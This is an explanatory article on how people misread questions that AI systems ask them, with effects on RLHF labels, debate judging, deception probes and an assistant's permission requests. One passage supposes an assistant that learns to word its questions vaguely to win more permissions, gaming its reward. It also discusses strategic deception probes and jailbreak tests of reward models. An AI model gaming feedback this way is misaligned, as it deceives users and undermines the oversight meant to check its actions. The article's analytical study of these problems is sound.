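# Semantic drift between the question an AI means to ask and the question a human answers

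## How a question can change meaning before it is answered

In the study of AI systems that learn from people, semantic drift is a mismatch between what a system needs to find out and the question a person thinks they are answering. (Linguists use the same term for the slow change of a word's meaning over time.) The mismatch matters because many AI systems get some of their guidance by asking people. An assistant asks its user for permission before it acts. A company pays people to pick the better of two chatbot replies, then trains the chatbot towards replies like the ones they picked. In both cases, software treats a person's answer as evidence about what the system needs to find out, but if the person was answering a different question, the answer is evidence about the wrong thing.

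Survey researchers have worked on the human side of this problem for decades, because a survey is of little use if people interpret the same question differently. Conrad and Schober (2000) trace the difficulty to how conversation works, since people can be confident that they understand each other only if they can discuss the topic until both believe they interpret it the same way. Printed questionnaires and pairs of buttons on a screen rarely allow that discussion.

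### From query to update

Five steps lead from a system's uncertainty to a revised estimate. The intended query is the information the system needs, and the system treats the answer as evidence about it. The rendered question is the words, options and screen the person sees. The understood question is the one the person thinks they are answering. The fourth step is the person's answer, and the fifth is the update, in which the system revises its estimate.

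Suppose an AI assistant manages the files on someone's computer. The disk is nearly full, and forty old videos take up most of the space. The assistant must get the user's permission before deleting them permanently, and it means to ask for that permission when it displays "Shall I clear these out?" For twenty years the user has deleted files by dragging them to the recycle bin, where she can recover them, so she thinks the assistant is asking whether to move the videos there. She clicks yes. The assistant takes this as permission for permanent deletion and erases the videos.

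The question lost part of its meaning when the program left out the word "permanently", and the user, from habit, thought of the recycle bin. The program then gave the yes too much weight. How far a yes should move the program's estimate depends on its human model, its assumption about how likely each answer is, given what the person wants. If that model had allowed for users who think of the recycle bin, the click would have counted for less, and the program might have asked again.

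Whether any of this did harm depends on how she would have answered the intended question. Drift is consequential when it changes the answer. If she never wanted to see the videos again, she would have said yes to either question, and the program's estimate was right by luck. The number of misunderstandings is therefore an upper limit on the number of cases of consequential drift, which may be much lower. Consequential drift is also hard to measure, because somebody has to put the intended question to her in words, and she may misread those too.

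### Four things that resemble drift

An answer can also mislead a system for other reasons, which need different remedies. For example, the user may hit the wrong button. Random error of this sort seems to be common in the judgements people give for AI training. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, where choosing at random would give about 50%. The sample is tiny, and some of the disagreement may not be error, because someone asked which answer they would prefer to receive might think about accuracy the first time and tone the second.

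Random error tends to cancel out over many answers, but drift may not. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgements, "helpful" may mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). A labeller who always reads it as "informative" can pass any test of consistency, but the system will still learn about the wrong quality if the question meant something else.

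Dishonesty is a separate matter. Strack and Schwarz, in *Asking Questions*, describe an older theory of surveys on which respondents know their own attitudes by introspection, so a false report can only be a lie, usually told to make a good impression. Researchers cast doubt on this theory when they found that changing only the order of questions could shift answers a great deal, since it is hard to see why a new order would give people a new motive to lie. If the file owner were dishonest, she would understand that the videos will be gone for good and would mind, but she would click yes anyway because a colleague is watching.

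Some people have no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a 1964 study by Converse in which interviewers asked the same people the same political questions months apart, and on several issues the answers were close to random. People without a view often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Consequential drift has no clear meaning for them, because they have no settled answer to the intended question for their actual answer to differ from.

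Lastly, the user may understand that deletion is permanent and agree to it, having forgotten that one of the videos is the only recording of her daughter's wedding. She understands the question correctly but answers it badly. Martin (2006), in *Survey Questionnaire Construction*, describes a common model in which a respondent interprets the question, retrieves information from memory, integrates it, and responds in the terms offered. In this model, drift occurs during interpretation, whereas forgetting the wedding video is a failure of retrieval. Better wording would not have prevented it, but showing thumbnails of the videos might have. Martin cautions that little research shows people perform these tasks in sequence.

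### Why people answer a different question

Listeners routinely take a speaker to mean more than the words themselves convey. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained this by a cooperative principle: people in conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at that point. Under his four groups of maxims, speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (quantity), avoid saying what they believe false or lack evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). A listener assumes that the speaker is following these maxims and looks for a reading that fits that assumption. In Grice's example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and another person replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison is pointless unless it hints at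 something, perhaps that the friend is the sort to give in to temptation.

A sensible answer to "Where do you live?" is New York when a foreign colleague asks, and the lower East Side when a colleague at a New York university asks. Strack and Schwarz use this example to show that a respondent has to work out what the questioner doesn't already know. According to Martin, people also assume that they should be able to answer the questions they are asked and that at least one of the options is true. They interpret each question as relevant to its apparent purpose and to their own situation, and they answer what they think the interviewer meant to ask.

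The file owner's reading follows from the same assumptions. A cooperative speaker about to do something irreversible would mention it. The question was casual and did not mention it, so presumably nothing irreversible was about to happen. This is a good inference about people, but it fails here because nothing in the program makes its questions more detailed when the stakes are higher.

Because people assume that a question must be answerable, some will give opinions on things that do not exist. About 30% of any representative sample will offer a view on a fictitious issue, according to Strack and Schwarz. An experiment they ran with Wänke in 1991 suggests that at least some of these views are reasonable answers to a question that the respondent has had to construct. They asked German university students what they thought of an "educational contribution", which the researchers had made up.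 Some of the students had just estimated tuition fees at American universities, and others had estimated how much the Swedish government pays each student in support. The first group took the contribution to be money that students would pay, while the second took it to be money that students would receive and liked it better.

In ordinary conversation, the questioner would soon correct someone who misunderstood the question. Strack and Schwarz observe that a standardised question brings no such feedback. Respondents do not learn whether they read it as the questioner meant it, and the questioner cannot tell from the answer. Respondents therefore rely more on whatever context they have, including features of the form that its designer may have chosen for convenience.

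People can also answer the wrong question without misreading the one they were asked. Kahneman and Frederick (2012), in *Representativeness Revisited* (first published in 2002), call it attribute substitution when a person who has to assess one attribute of a thing instead assesses a related attribute that comes more readily to mind. For example, Kahneman (2018) writes in the online text of his Nobel lecture that people who have to estimate the share of long-distance relationships that end within a year may instead judge how easily they can think of couples who split up quickly.

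One experiment used a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who was tidy, rather dull and designed to fit the less popular fields of study. One group ranked nine fields by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group, made up of psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be in them, after learning that the sketch was based on personality tests of doubtful value from his school days. Because this evidence was so poor, the second group should have ranked larger fields as more likely, but Tom tended to resemble students in smaller fields (resemblance and estimated field size correlated at −.65). The group's average likelihood ranking correlated at .97 with the average resemblance ranking.

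Kahneman considers whether the psychology students took "likely" to mean "similar", which would make this a case of drift after all. He finds it very unlikely that educated people have a concept of probability that coincides with similarity, though he grants that people may read some questions this way, such as one about the probable winner of a basketball game. Misreading and substitution would both produce the correlation, so his case rests on plausibility. He thinks people who substitute are not confused about the question, but "simply fail to notice that they are answering a different one". When they do notice, they revise the answer or drop it.

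If he is right, attribute substitution falls just outside the definition of drift, because the person first understands the question as intended and the substitution happens before they answer. A system that learns from the answer is misled either way, but the difference matters a good deal for research. An interviewer who asks people what they took a question to mean should often catch a conversational reinterpretation but will tend to miss a substitution, because people who substituted will sincerely repeat the original question.

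### Three AI settings

In reward learning from human feedback, people compare samples of an AI system's behaviour, a reward model learns from the comparisons to score behaviour, and the system is then trained to get high scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to simulated robots and Atari games. Raters watched two clips of a second or two each and chose one, or clicked "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers fitted the reward model on the assumption that a rater prefers clip 1 with probability exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards the model assigns to the clips, and they added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Under this human model, the intended query is which clip has more reward by the rater's own preferences. But raters read an instruction to select the clip "in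 which better things happen", with a guide to what counts as better in each task. For the driving game Enduro, one version of the guide favoured passing other cars and another favoured staying level with them, so the same two clips could call for opposite answers. A rater with the wrong version in mind would err in a consistent direction, but the formula accounts only for random errors.

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for a person to judge unaided. In the original version, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two systems each give an answer and take turns making short statements, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In one example, about where to go on vacation, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects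 that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then has to decide only about passports, and that decision is treated as a decision about the vacation. The judge is meant to decide which answer to the original question is right, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) accordingly defines debate error as the deviation of the outcome from the true answer. But under the sample instruction in *AI safety via debate*, the winner is the agent who "said the most useful true thing", and a judge could follow it faithfully and reward a true and useful remark made in defence of the wrong answer. In the trials for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges could interact with the debaters and gave probabilities, which lets a judge express doubt about the answer, though a judge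 who has misread the question may not feel any.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as truth or deception, from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. Researchers build one by running labelled examples through the model and training the classifier to predict the labels from the activations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). Google DeepMind already runs probes in public versions of its Gemini model to catch misuse, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind them. The intended question is about the model, for example whether it is trying to deceive its user. No person answers that question while the probe runs, because the human answers were given earlier, as labels on the training examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with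 Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want a detector to find strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. But the examples available to researchers often show something else, such as a model playing a deceitful character on instruction, or one whose prompt may have changed what it treats as true. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) attributes 70.6% of the variance in deception probes' performance to the choice of instructions used in training them.

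### What each kind of study can observe

Most research covers only one or two links of the chain. Researchers in the programme behind *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* study the understood question. They check whether respondents' concepts match those of the survey's designers, sometimes by questioning people afterwards, as Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad did about what counts as smoking a cigarette. Researchers who test wording usually use a split sample, giving different versions of the questionnaire to random parts of the sample. They compare the answers and infer the understood question from them. AI researchers sometimes know the right answer in advance, so they can measure the error at the end of the chain, but they can't always tell where it arose.

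| Kind of study | Link in the chain that it observes |
|---|---|
| Comprehension studies, which check what people took a question to mean | Rendered question to understood question |
| Wording experiments | Rendered question to answer, compared across groups |
| Consistency tests on AI training labels | Rendered question to answer, compared within one person |
| Reward-learning experiments with a known true reward | Answer to update |
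| User studies of robots and assistants that ask for help | Rendered question to answer, and sometimes the system's next action |
| Debate trials | Intended query to answer, with the judge's verdict set against the right one |
| Tests of probes | Labels to update, with the probe's output set against the intended property |

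## What a learner gets wrong when it updates on the wrong question

The file assistant gave one click too much weight. How much too much depends on how often people misread its question and what they say when they do. A learner that follows Bayes' rule starts with an estimate of what the person wants, then shifts it towards whichever wish makes the answer more likely. It takes these likelihoods from its human model, which usually describes someone who read the question as intended. If some people answer a different question, the real likelihood of an answer is a mixture:

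P(answer) = (1 − d) × P(answer | intended query) + d × P(answer | understood question)

The drift rate, d, is the share of answers that people give to a different question from the one the AI meant to ask. A learner that uses only P(answer | intended query), which also depends on what the person wants, assumes that d is zero.

### Three yeses from the same person

Suppose half of all users want their old videos permanently deleted. Suppose also that 70% of users understand the assistant's question, and 95% of those answer in line with their wish. The other 30% think the assistant is asking about moving the videos to the recycle bin, and 90% of them say yes whether or not they want permanent deletion, because they expect to be able to get the files back.

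The assistant's model of the human omits the 30% of users who misread the question and say yes 90% of the time, whatever they want. After one yes, its estimate that the user wants permanent deletion rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05), or 95%. But a user who wants the videos erased says yes with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.935, and a user who wants to keep them says yes with probability 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.305. The correct estimate is 0.935 / (0.935 + 0.305), or about 75%. An assistant that deletes after a single yes will therefore be wrong about one time in four, rather than the one in twenty it expects.

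Making the assistant ask the same question three times helps much less than it seems to, because a user who thought of the recycle bin the first time will probably think of it again. In the table, we assume that she always does and that her answers are otherwise independent. The last column shows the results if the assistant rewords the question each time and each wording misleads a fresh 30% of users.

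| Yeses so far | Assistant's estimate | Correct estimate, same wording | Correct estimate, new wording each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 78% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 79% | 97% |

The assistant's own calculation gives no reason to reword the question, since it treats every yes as equally good evidence.

### When more answers help

Misreading does less damage when it doesn't bias answers in one direction. Suppose the 30% who misread the question answered by tossing a coin, and that each new question misled a fresh 30%. Users who want the videos erased would then say yes 81.5% of the time, and the others 18.5%. The assistant would be too confident early on, but if it kept asking, most of the answers would match what the user wants. Each answer would carry about a third as much information as one from a person who always understands, so the assistant would need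 nearly three times as many.

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its users would like old videos erased permanently. The true share is 20%, and the misreaders say yes 90% of the time, as before, so about 43% of all answers are yes. The company's software estimates the share of willing users, s, by setting the yes rate equal to 0.05 + 0.9s, which gives 42%. A million answers would give the same figure with a smaller margin of error. If the company also asks about duplicate photos, in words that nobody misreads, and 35% of users want those erased, the software will wrongly rank old videos above duplicate photos. Coin-tossers would pull both estimates towards a half, but the ranking would still be correct if they were equally common for both questions.

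The statistician Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966. Under fairly mild conditions, even when every hypothesis a Bayesian learner considers is false, its estimates settle, as data accumulate, on the hypotheses that come closest to reproducing the data. Closeness here means low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The closest hypothesis may still be a bad one. In the company's case, 42% reproduces the yes rate exactly, so checking how well the model fits the answers would not reveal the error.

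### The usual human model

Chatbot developers mostly ask people for comparisons, and they need a model of how people answer those too. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model for video clips, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) presents it as a standard choice for chatbots. In this model, only the difference in value between two replies matters. If A is worth x more than B, people prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training starts from the recorded choices and searches for the values that make them most likely.

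Under this model, people disagree about two replies only because the replies are close in value. Suppose reply A is more accurate and reply B is friendlier. Of the labellers who judge accuracy, 95% prefer A, which corresponds to a difference in value of 2.9. If 30% of labellers think the question is about friendliness, and 90% of those pick B, then A wins 69.5% of comparisons and the fitted difference shrinks to 0.8. If 60% think so, A loses most comparisons. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained chatbot close to an earlier version, as Liu and colleagues describe. This limits how much a wrong score can change the chatbot, but it does not correct the score.

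In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what a reward model learns when its input omits something that affects labellers' choices. They call the missing information "hidden context", and it includes differences in how labellers interpret the instructions. They proved that, with enough comparisons, the fitted scores rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the average probability that it beats another reply. If hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every reply, this ranking matches a ranking by average value. Otherwise it may not, because a comparison records which reply someone preferred but not how strongly.

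Their main experiment comes close to a controlled test of drift. In a public dataset from Anthropic, labellers chose the more helpful and honest reply in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained a reward model on both halves without marking which question each label answered. This put the model in the same position as if half the labellers had misunderstood the question, though none had. The researchers then tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick chatbots into harmful replies. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

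### How wrong the human model can be

Most of the theory about incorrect models of humans concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do. Answering a question is a very short piece of behaviour, so the results are relevant to questions too, but some of the errors they cover, such as misjudging how far ahead someone plans, matter less.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one alarming theorem and one reassuring one. The alarming one applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of recorded actions and any human model, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The construction is contrived,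 because this person oddly favours the exact actions in the record over nearly identical ones.

Under the reassuring theorem, the expected error in the reward is at most a constant times the average divergence between the person and the model, so better human models guarantee better inferences. The theorem requires strong log-concavity, which means the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as the reward parameters change. Hong and colleagues argue that many natural biases satisfy this condition, but drift like that in the file example does not. Misreaders alone keep the chance of a yes above 27%, however much the user wants to keep the videos. If the yes rate among people who understand the question follows a Bradley–Terry curve, the logarithm of the overall yes rate curves upwards wherever the rate among those people is below about 35%. The guarantee therefore does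 not cover users who mostly want to keep their files.

Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. They trained a policy to imitate the players, then tried human models that blended this policy with near-optimal play. The inferred reward improved as the blend moved towards the imitation. This is encouraging, but each improvement to the human model in the test brought it directly closer to the true behaviour, and a designer guessing how people misread a question doesn't know which changes would do that.

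Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how that paper measures error. Two reward functions whose values are all close to zero can be almost identical numerically and still rank every course of action in opposite orders. Using a measure based on the ranking, they proved that if behaviour varies continuously with reward in a human model, even a tiny mistake in the model can lead to a nearly complete reversal. For example, if someone hardly cares about deletion, a slight preference for it and a slight preference against it produce nearly the same behaviour. But their measure doesn't account for how much people care, so it counts a reversal as severe even when little is at stake. The theorem rules out a guarantee against reversals, but it doesn't show that large, harmful errors are common.

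An earlier result, from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), is more useful for questions. It concerns a learner with unlimited data that assumes Boltzmann rationality, which generalises Bradley–Terry to any set of actions. Skalse and Abate proved that this learner still identifies the best course of action if the real person takes every action sometimes and the best action more often than any other. To get the full ranking right, the learner can be wrong only about how noisy people are. In the file example, users who want to keep the videos say yes 30.5% of the time on average, so "no" is their most common answer and would remain so until the drift rate passed about 53%. This protects an assistant whose users read each new question afresh, but not one that keeps asking the same user who misreads the question, because she says yes 90% of the time.

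A more sophisticated model of the human can make a learner do worse. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares people who simply pursue a goal with people who act to teach a robot the goal. If walking on the grass is allowed, someone teaching this will walk on it, while someone just crossing the park may take the pavement. A robot that assumes the second person is teaching will conclude that the grass is off limits. The file owner made a similar inference when she took the missing word "permanently" to mean that nothing permanent would happen. Milli and Dragan proved that a robot never does worse by treating a teacher as an ordinary walker than by treating an ordinary walker as a teacher.

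Milli and Dragan checked this on routes that 60 people had taken through grids of safe and dangerous tiles. Even when participants knew that another person would learn from their route, the robot that took people literally inferred the rules slightly more accurately than the one that assumed teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. This seems to be partly because only 70% of the would-be teachers behaved more like the model of a teacher than like the model of an ordinary walker. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell to 90%, a drop too small to explain its poor results with real people.

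They also proved that one human model can predict behaviour better than another and still lead to worse inferences about people's goals. In their example, one model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that its rival does. But it treats one ambiguous action as no evidence, while the rival counts that action as evidence for the true goals and so gives them a higher probability. A developer who picks the human model that best predicts labellers' clicks may therefore pick one that is worse at inferring their goals.

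### Choosing what to ask

Labels are expensive, so researchers have designed systems that choose the most informative comparisons. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue for asking about near-ties, pairs of replies that are close in value, because the learner is least sure which is better. This strategy makes sense if, as their proofs assume, some setting of the learner's model of the human is exactly true.

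A misreading most easily reverses comparisons that are nearly tied. In the earlier example, 30% of labellers judge friendliness and pick reply B 90% of the time. If 95% of the others prefer A, A still wins. If only 60% of them do, A wins 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 45% of the comparisons, and the learner wrongly ranks B higher. To rank A higher, it needs more than about 67% of the labellers who understood the question to prefer A. A system that looks for close comparisons will therefore collect more of the labels that mislead it. Testing the reward model on held-out labels won't reveal the error if the people who supplied them misread the question in the same way.

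A learner that benefits from particular answers may also gain by choosing how to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will accept a parent's answer on whether to become a banker or a doctor. Success as a banker is worth 10 to the child if it has settled on banking, and success as a doctor is worth 1 if it has settled on medicine. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child does best by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's own actions change which goals it can expect to end up with.

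Two wordings can play the role of the two parents. In the file example, "Shall I clear these out?" gets a yes 62% of the time, while a question nobody misreads would get one 50% of the time. If developers reward the assistant for freeing disk space with permission, and any yes counts as permission, the vague wording gets more reward. This incentive exists only if the assistant predicts answers better than it interprets them. A learner that used one consistent human model for both could not expect any wording to shift its estimate in a chosen direction, because Bayes' rule already accounts for the answers it expects. But an assistant would be riggable if it learned by trial and error which phrases get a yes while a fixed rule decided what a yes means.

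Armstrong and colleagues show that keeping the average outcome fixed is not enough. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent can arrange beforehand to be rewarded for its opponent's wins. It is still equally likely to be rewarded for a White win or a Black win, but it can now earn the reward by losing on purpose. They therefore recommend the stronger condition that what the agent learns depend only on facts it cannot influence. Requiring the assistant to use one fixed wording would remove its incentive to look for a more rewarding one, but people would still misread the fixed wording if it were vague.

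### Treating the reading as unknown

A learner could avoid these errors by treating each person's reading of the question as a hidden variable and estimating it along with what the person wants. This works if the learner knows the drift rate and how misreaders answer. The assistant would then reach the correct estimates in the table, 75% after one yes and 79% after three. *Human irrationality* (2021) supports the idea with simulated people who have various biases. Wrongly assuming that these people were Boltzmann-rational harmed inference far more than the differences between their biases did when the learner knew each person's bias.

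The drift rate is hard to learn from the answers alone. A yes rate of 62% is equally consistent with 63% of users wanting deletion and nobody misreading the question, 50% wanting it and 30% misreading, or 17% wanting it and 60% misreading. More answers of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases. Asking one person repeatedly could in principle, because a misreader says yes 90% of the time and someone who understands the question and wants deletion says yes 95% of the time. But it would take around 180 identical questions to favour one explanation over the other by 20 to 1, and if misreaders also said yes 95% of the time, no number of questions would be enough.

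Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much broader version. They split behaviour into what a person wants and a "planner" that turns wants into actions, mistakes included. Any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants, given a suitable planner. A user who says yes to deletion may want it and answer sensibly, or want the opposite and get everything backwards. Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simpler explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the backwards explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, and that some absurd ones are simpler still, such as a person who wants nothing and acts by fixed rules. A learner therefore needs assumptions about people that it cannot get from watching them. Designers do have such assumptions, for instance that few people get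 everything backwards, so the theorem is a bigger problem for the hope that a system could discover how people misread its questions with no help at all.

A learner can sometimes detect that something hidden is affecting its labels without knowing what it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each reply a range of possible scores. In one version, the reply itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels, 77% for the harmlessness labels and 53% for the two pooled. In another, scoring each reply near the bottom of its range cut the preference for harmful replies to 13.4%, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points. But a wide range does not show which reading of the question was intended, and if every labeller misreads the question in the same way, the range may be no wider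 than usual.

Knowing which questions people misread may not be enough for a learner to correct for the misreading. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies feedback that is biased in an unknown fraction of situations, and argues that a flag marking those situations would let a learner overcome the bias with a modest number of queries. The argument has a gap, because it compares a world where option A is better and people slightly favour the better option with a world where B is better and people slightly favour the worse one. People slightly favour A in both worlds, so their answers are the same, and the flag cannot help unless the learner also knows whether the misreading leads people to favour the better or the worse option.

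A designer can estimate how many users understood a question by putting it to people whose wishes are already known. Suppose the assistant asks some users who have separately requested that their videos be permanently erased, and others who have marked theirs as files to keep. If everyone understood, the yes rates would be 95% and 5%, a gap of 90 percentage points. If the actual rates are 93.5% and 30.5%, the gap is 63 points. Misreaders say yes equally often in both groups, so they add nothing to the gap, and the share of users who understood is 63/90 = 0.7. The designer still has to assume that users knew what they were doing when they made those earlier choices.

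## Studies that check what respondents understood

The 30% drift rate in the file example was an assumption. Survey researchers have tried to measure real rates. Unlike a learner that sees only the answers, they can go back to respondents, find out how they understood the question, and ask it again with a definition.

### Asking people what a question meant

Before a survey goes out, its designers often test the questions on a few people in cognitive interviews. Behr et al. describe two main techniques. In the think-aloud technique, respondents say what they are thinking as they answer. In probing, the interviewer asks follow-up questions, such as why someone chose one option over another. Both can reveal interpretations the designers had not considered.

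A probe may create the interpretation it is meant to uncover. The file owner may never have considered what "clear these out" covers when she clicked yes, and if an interviewer asks her, she will work out an answer on the spot. Probes can also lead people, as Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests, so "Did you think the files would go to the recycle bin?" may get a yes from people who hadn't thought that.

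A respondent's reading of a question may also change over time. *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) cites Belson's *The design and understanding of survey questions* (1981) among the evidence that people differ in what they ordinarily take a survey term to cover, and that the same person's idea of it sometimes changes from one occasion to the next. A respondent who is asked ten minutes later how she understood a question could therefore answer honestly and still describe a different reading from the one she used.

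### What counts as smoking a cigarette

One way around these problems is to check whether respondents' interpretation of a question changed their answer. Schober, Suessbrick and Conrad (2018), in *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, did this in 131 interviews about tobacco use. They asked what respondents had meant by ordinary expressions such as "smoking" and "every day", and after the interview they asked the same questions again with standard definitions. Once they had the definition, 12% of respondents changed their answer to whether they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their entire life.

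In an earlier account of the smoking research, in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, Conrad and Schober describe a wide range of readings of the plain-looking question about 100 cigarettes. Some people counted marijuana, pipes or cigars. Others left out cigarettes that they had only taken a puff from or had not bought themselves. These differences don't change the answer for someone who has smoked a pack a day for years or has never smoked anything, but they matter for people in between, such as someone who used to accept cigarettes at parties.

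The earlier account covers 125 New Yorkers who answered official US survey questions about tobacco over the telephone in a laboratory. They then completed a multiple-choice questionnaire about what the terms meant, and finally answered the survey questions again by themselves, this time with definitions. In just over 59% of cases, a respondent's concept differed from the designers' on at least one feature. Respondents corrected their answers in the second round in 45% of those cases, which works out to about 27% of all answers. Drift was very common in this survey, but more than half of it had no effect on the answer.

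Even 27% may overestimate consequential drift. People sometimes change an answer because they remember something or were careless the first time. These respondents had also just spent time choosing between possible meanings, which probably made them more careful, and some may have found it easier to admit to smoking on a form than to an interviewer. But the estimate could also be too low, because a multiple-choice questionnaire can detect only the misreadings its designers thought to list. The samples are also small. Twelve per cent of 131 people is about 16, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 7% to 19%.

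An error on this question affects later ones, because the answer determines whether the survey treats someone as a smoker. In the 125-person study, 10% of respondents took the wrong path through the survey. In a questionnaire in the *Smoking and Tobacco Use* series from CDC, the US public health agency, the interviewer shows a card listing which products to include and which to leave out. A "no" ends the section, so anyone who gives that answer because they misunderstood the question despite the card has no later chance to correct it.

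Wrong yeses and wrong noes may cancel out in the estimated number of smokers, but that doesn't help a system that acts on each person's answer separately, as the file assistant does.

### Standardized and conversational interviews

In one telephone survey, an interviewer asked whether the respondent had done any work for pay in the past week. The respondent was still getting paid, but school was out. The interviewer said, "It's your call," and took the answer as a yes, although it should have been a no under the survey's definition.

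The interviewer had done what her training required. In strictly standardized interviewing, every respondent hears the same words, and an interviewer asked what a question means may only repeat it or say something neutral, such as "Whatever it means to you." This is meant to stop interviewers from influencing the answers. If each one explained the question in her own way, differences between respondents' answers might come from the interviewers. In conversational interviewing, the interviewer first reads the question as written but can then say whatever helps the respondent understand it as the designers meant it. Asking people on a screen to pick the better of two chatbot replies is normally close to strictly standardized interviewing.

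Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004), in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, compared the two approaches in a setting where they knew the right answers. Professional interviewers from the US Census Bureau telephoned 109 people in a laboratory and asked 12 questions from government surveys. The respondents answered about fictional people, using floor plans, job descriptions and receipts that the interviewers could not see. Half the cases were straightforward and half were complicated. For the question "Has Kelly purchased or had expenses for household furniture?", a straightforward receipt might show an end table. The complicated version showed a floor lamp, which the official definition excludes.

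In straightforward cases, people almost always answered correctly, no matter how the interviewer behaved. The table shows accuracy in complicated cases, taken from Conrad and Schober's 2005 review, and the median length of the whole interview.

| What the interviewer could do | Correct answers in complicated cases | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Never explain a term | 28% | 3.4 |
| Read out the definition if asked | 59% | 7.8 |
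| Explain in her own words if asked | 55% | 7.4 |
| Read out the definition, asked or not | 66% | 7.6 |
| Explain in her own words, asked or not | 87% | 11.5 |

Several of these were yes-or-no questions, which random guessing would get right half the time. A score of 28% therefore suggests that ordinary readings differ from the official ones in a consistent direction. The improvement seems to come from the content of the explanation rather than the extra attention. In 46 complicated cases, interviewers read or explained only irrelevant parts of the definition, and respondents were right 33% of the time, hardly better than with no explanation.

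The comparison is imperfect because the researchers collected the data for the first and last rows in 1996 and for the other three in 1998, though they used the same questions and similar respondents. A harder problem is that "correct" means in agreement with an official definition, and some official definitions are odd. Under them, a den that someone sleeps in every night is not a bedroom, and a babysitter who works for four families has one job. Someone who counts a lamp as furniture understands English, but the answer still misleads the agency, which wants a count under its own definition.

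In a second study, Schober and colleagues asked 11 Census Bureau interviewers to work as they normally did, and their respondents were not much more accurate than the strict group's. They answered correctly in 98% of straightforward cases and 36% of complicated ones. The interviewers departed from strict practice on about a fifth of the questions, and when they did so in complicated cases, accuracy was 79%. They may have chosen to depart from the script in cases that were easier to correct, though 79% is close to the 87% in the first study.

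Half of the cases in both studies were complicated by design, so the results don't show how often people misread questions about their own lives. They do suggest trouble for an assistant that acts alone in routine cases and asks its user only about unusual ones, because it would ask most of its questions in the conditions where people did worst.

### A national experiment

Conrad and Schober repeated the comparison with a national sample of American households to find out how common complicated cases are. Interviewers telephoned 227 people twice, about a week apart, and asked the same ten questions about housing and recent purchases. The first interview was strictly standardized for everyone. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 118 people to another standardized interview and 109 to a conversational one.

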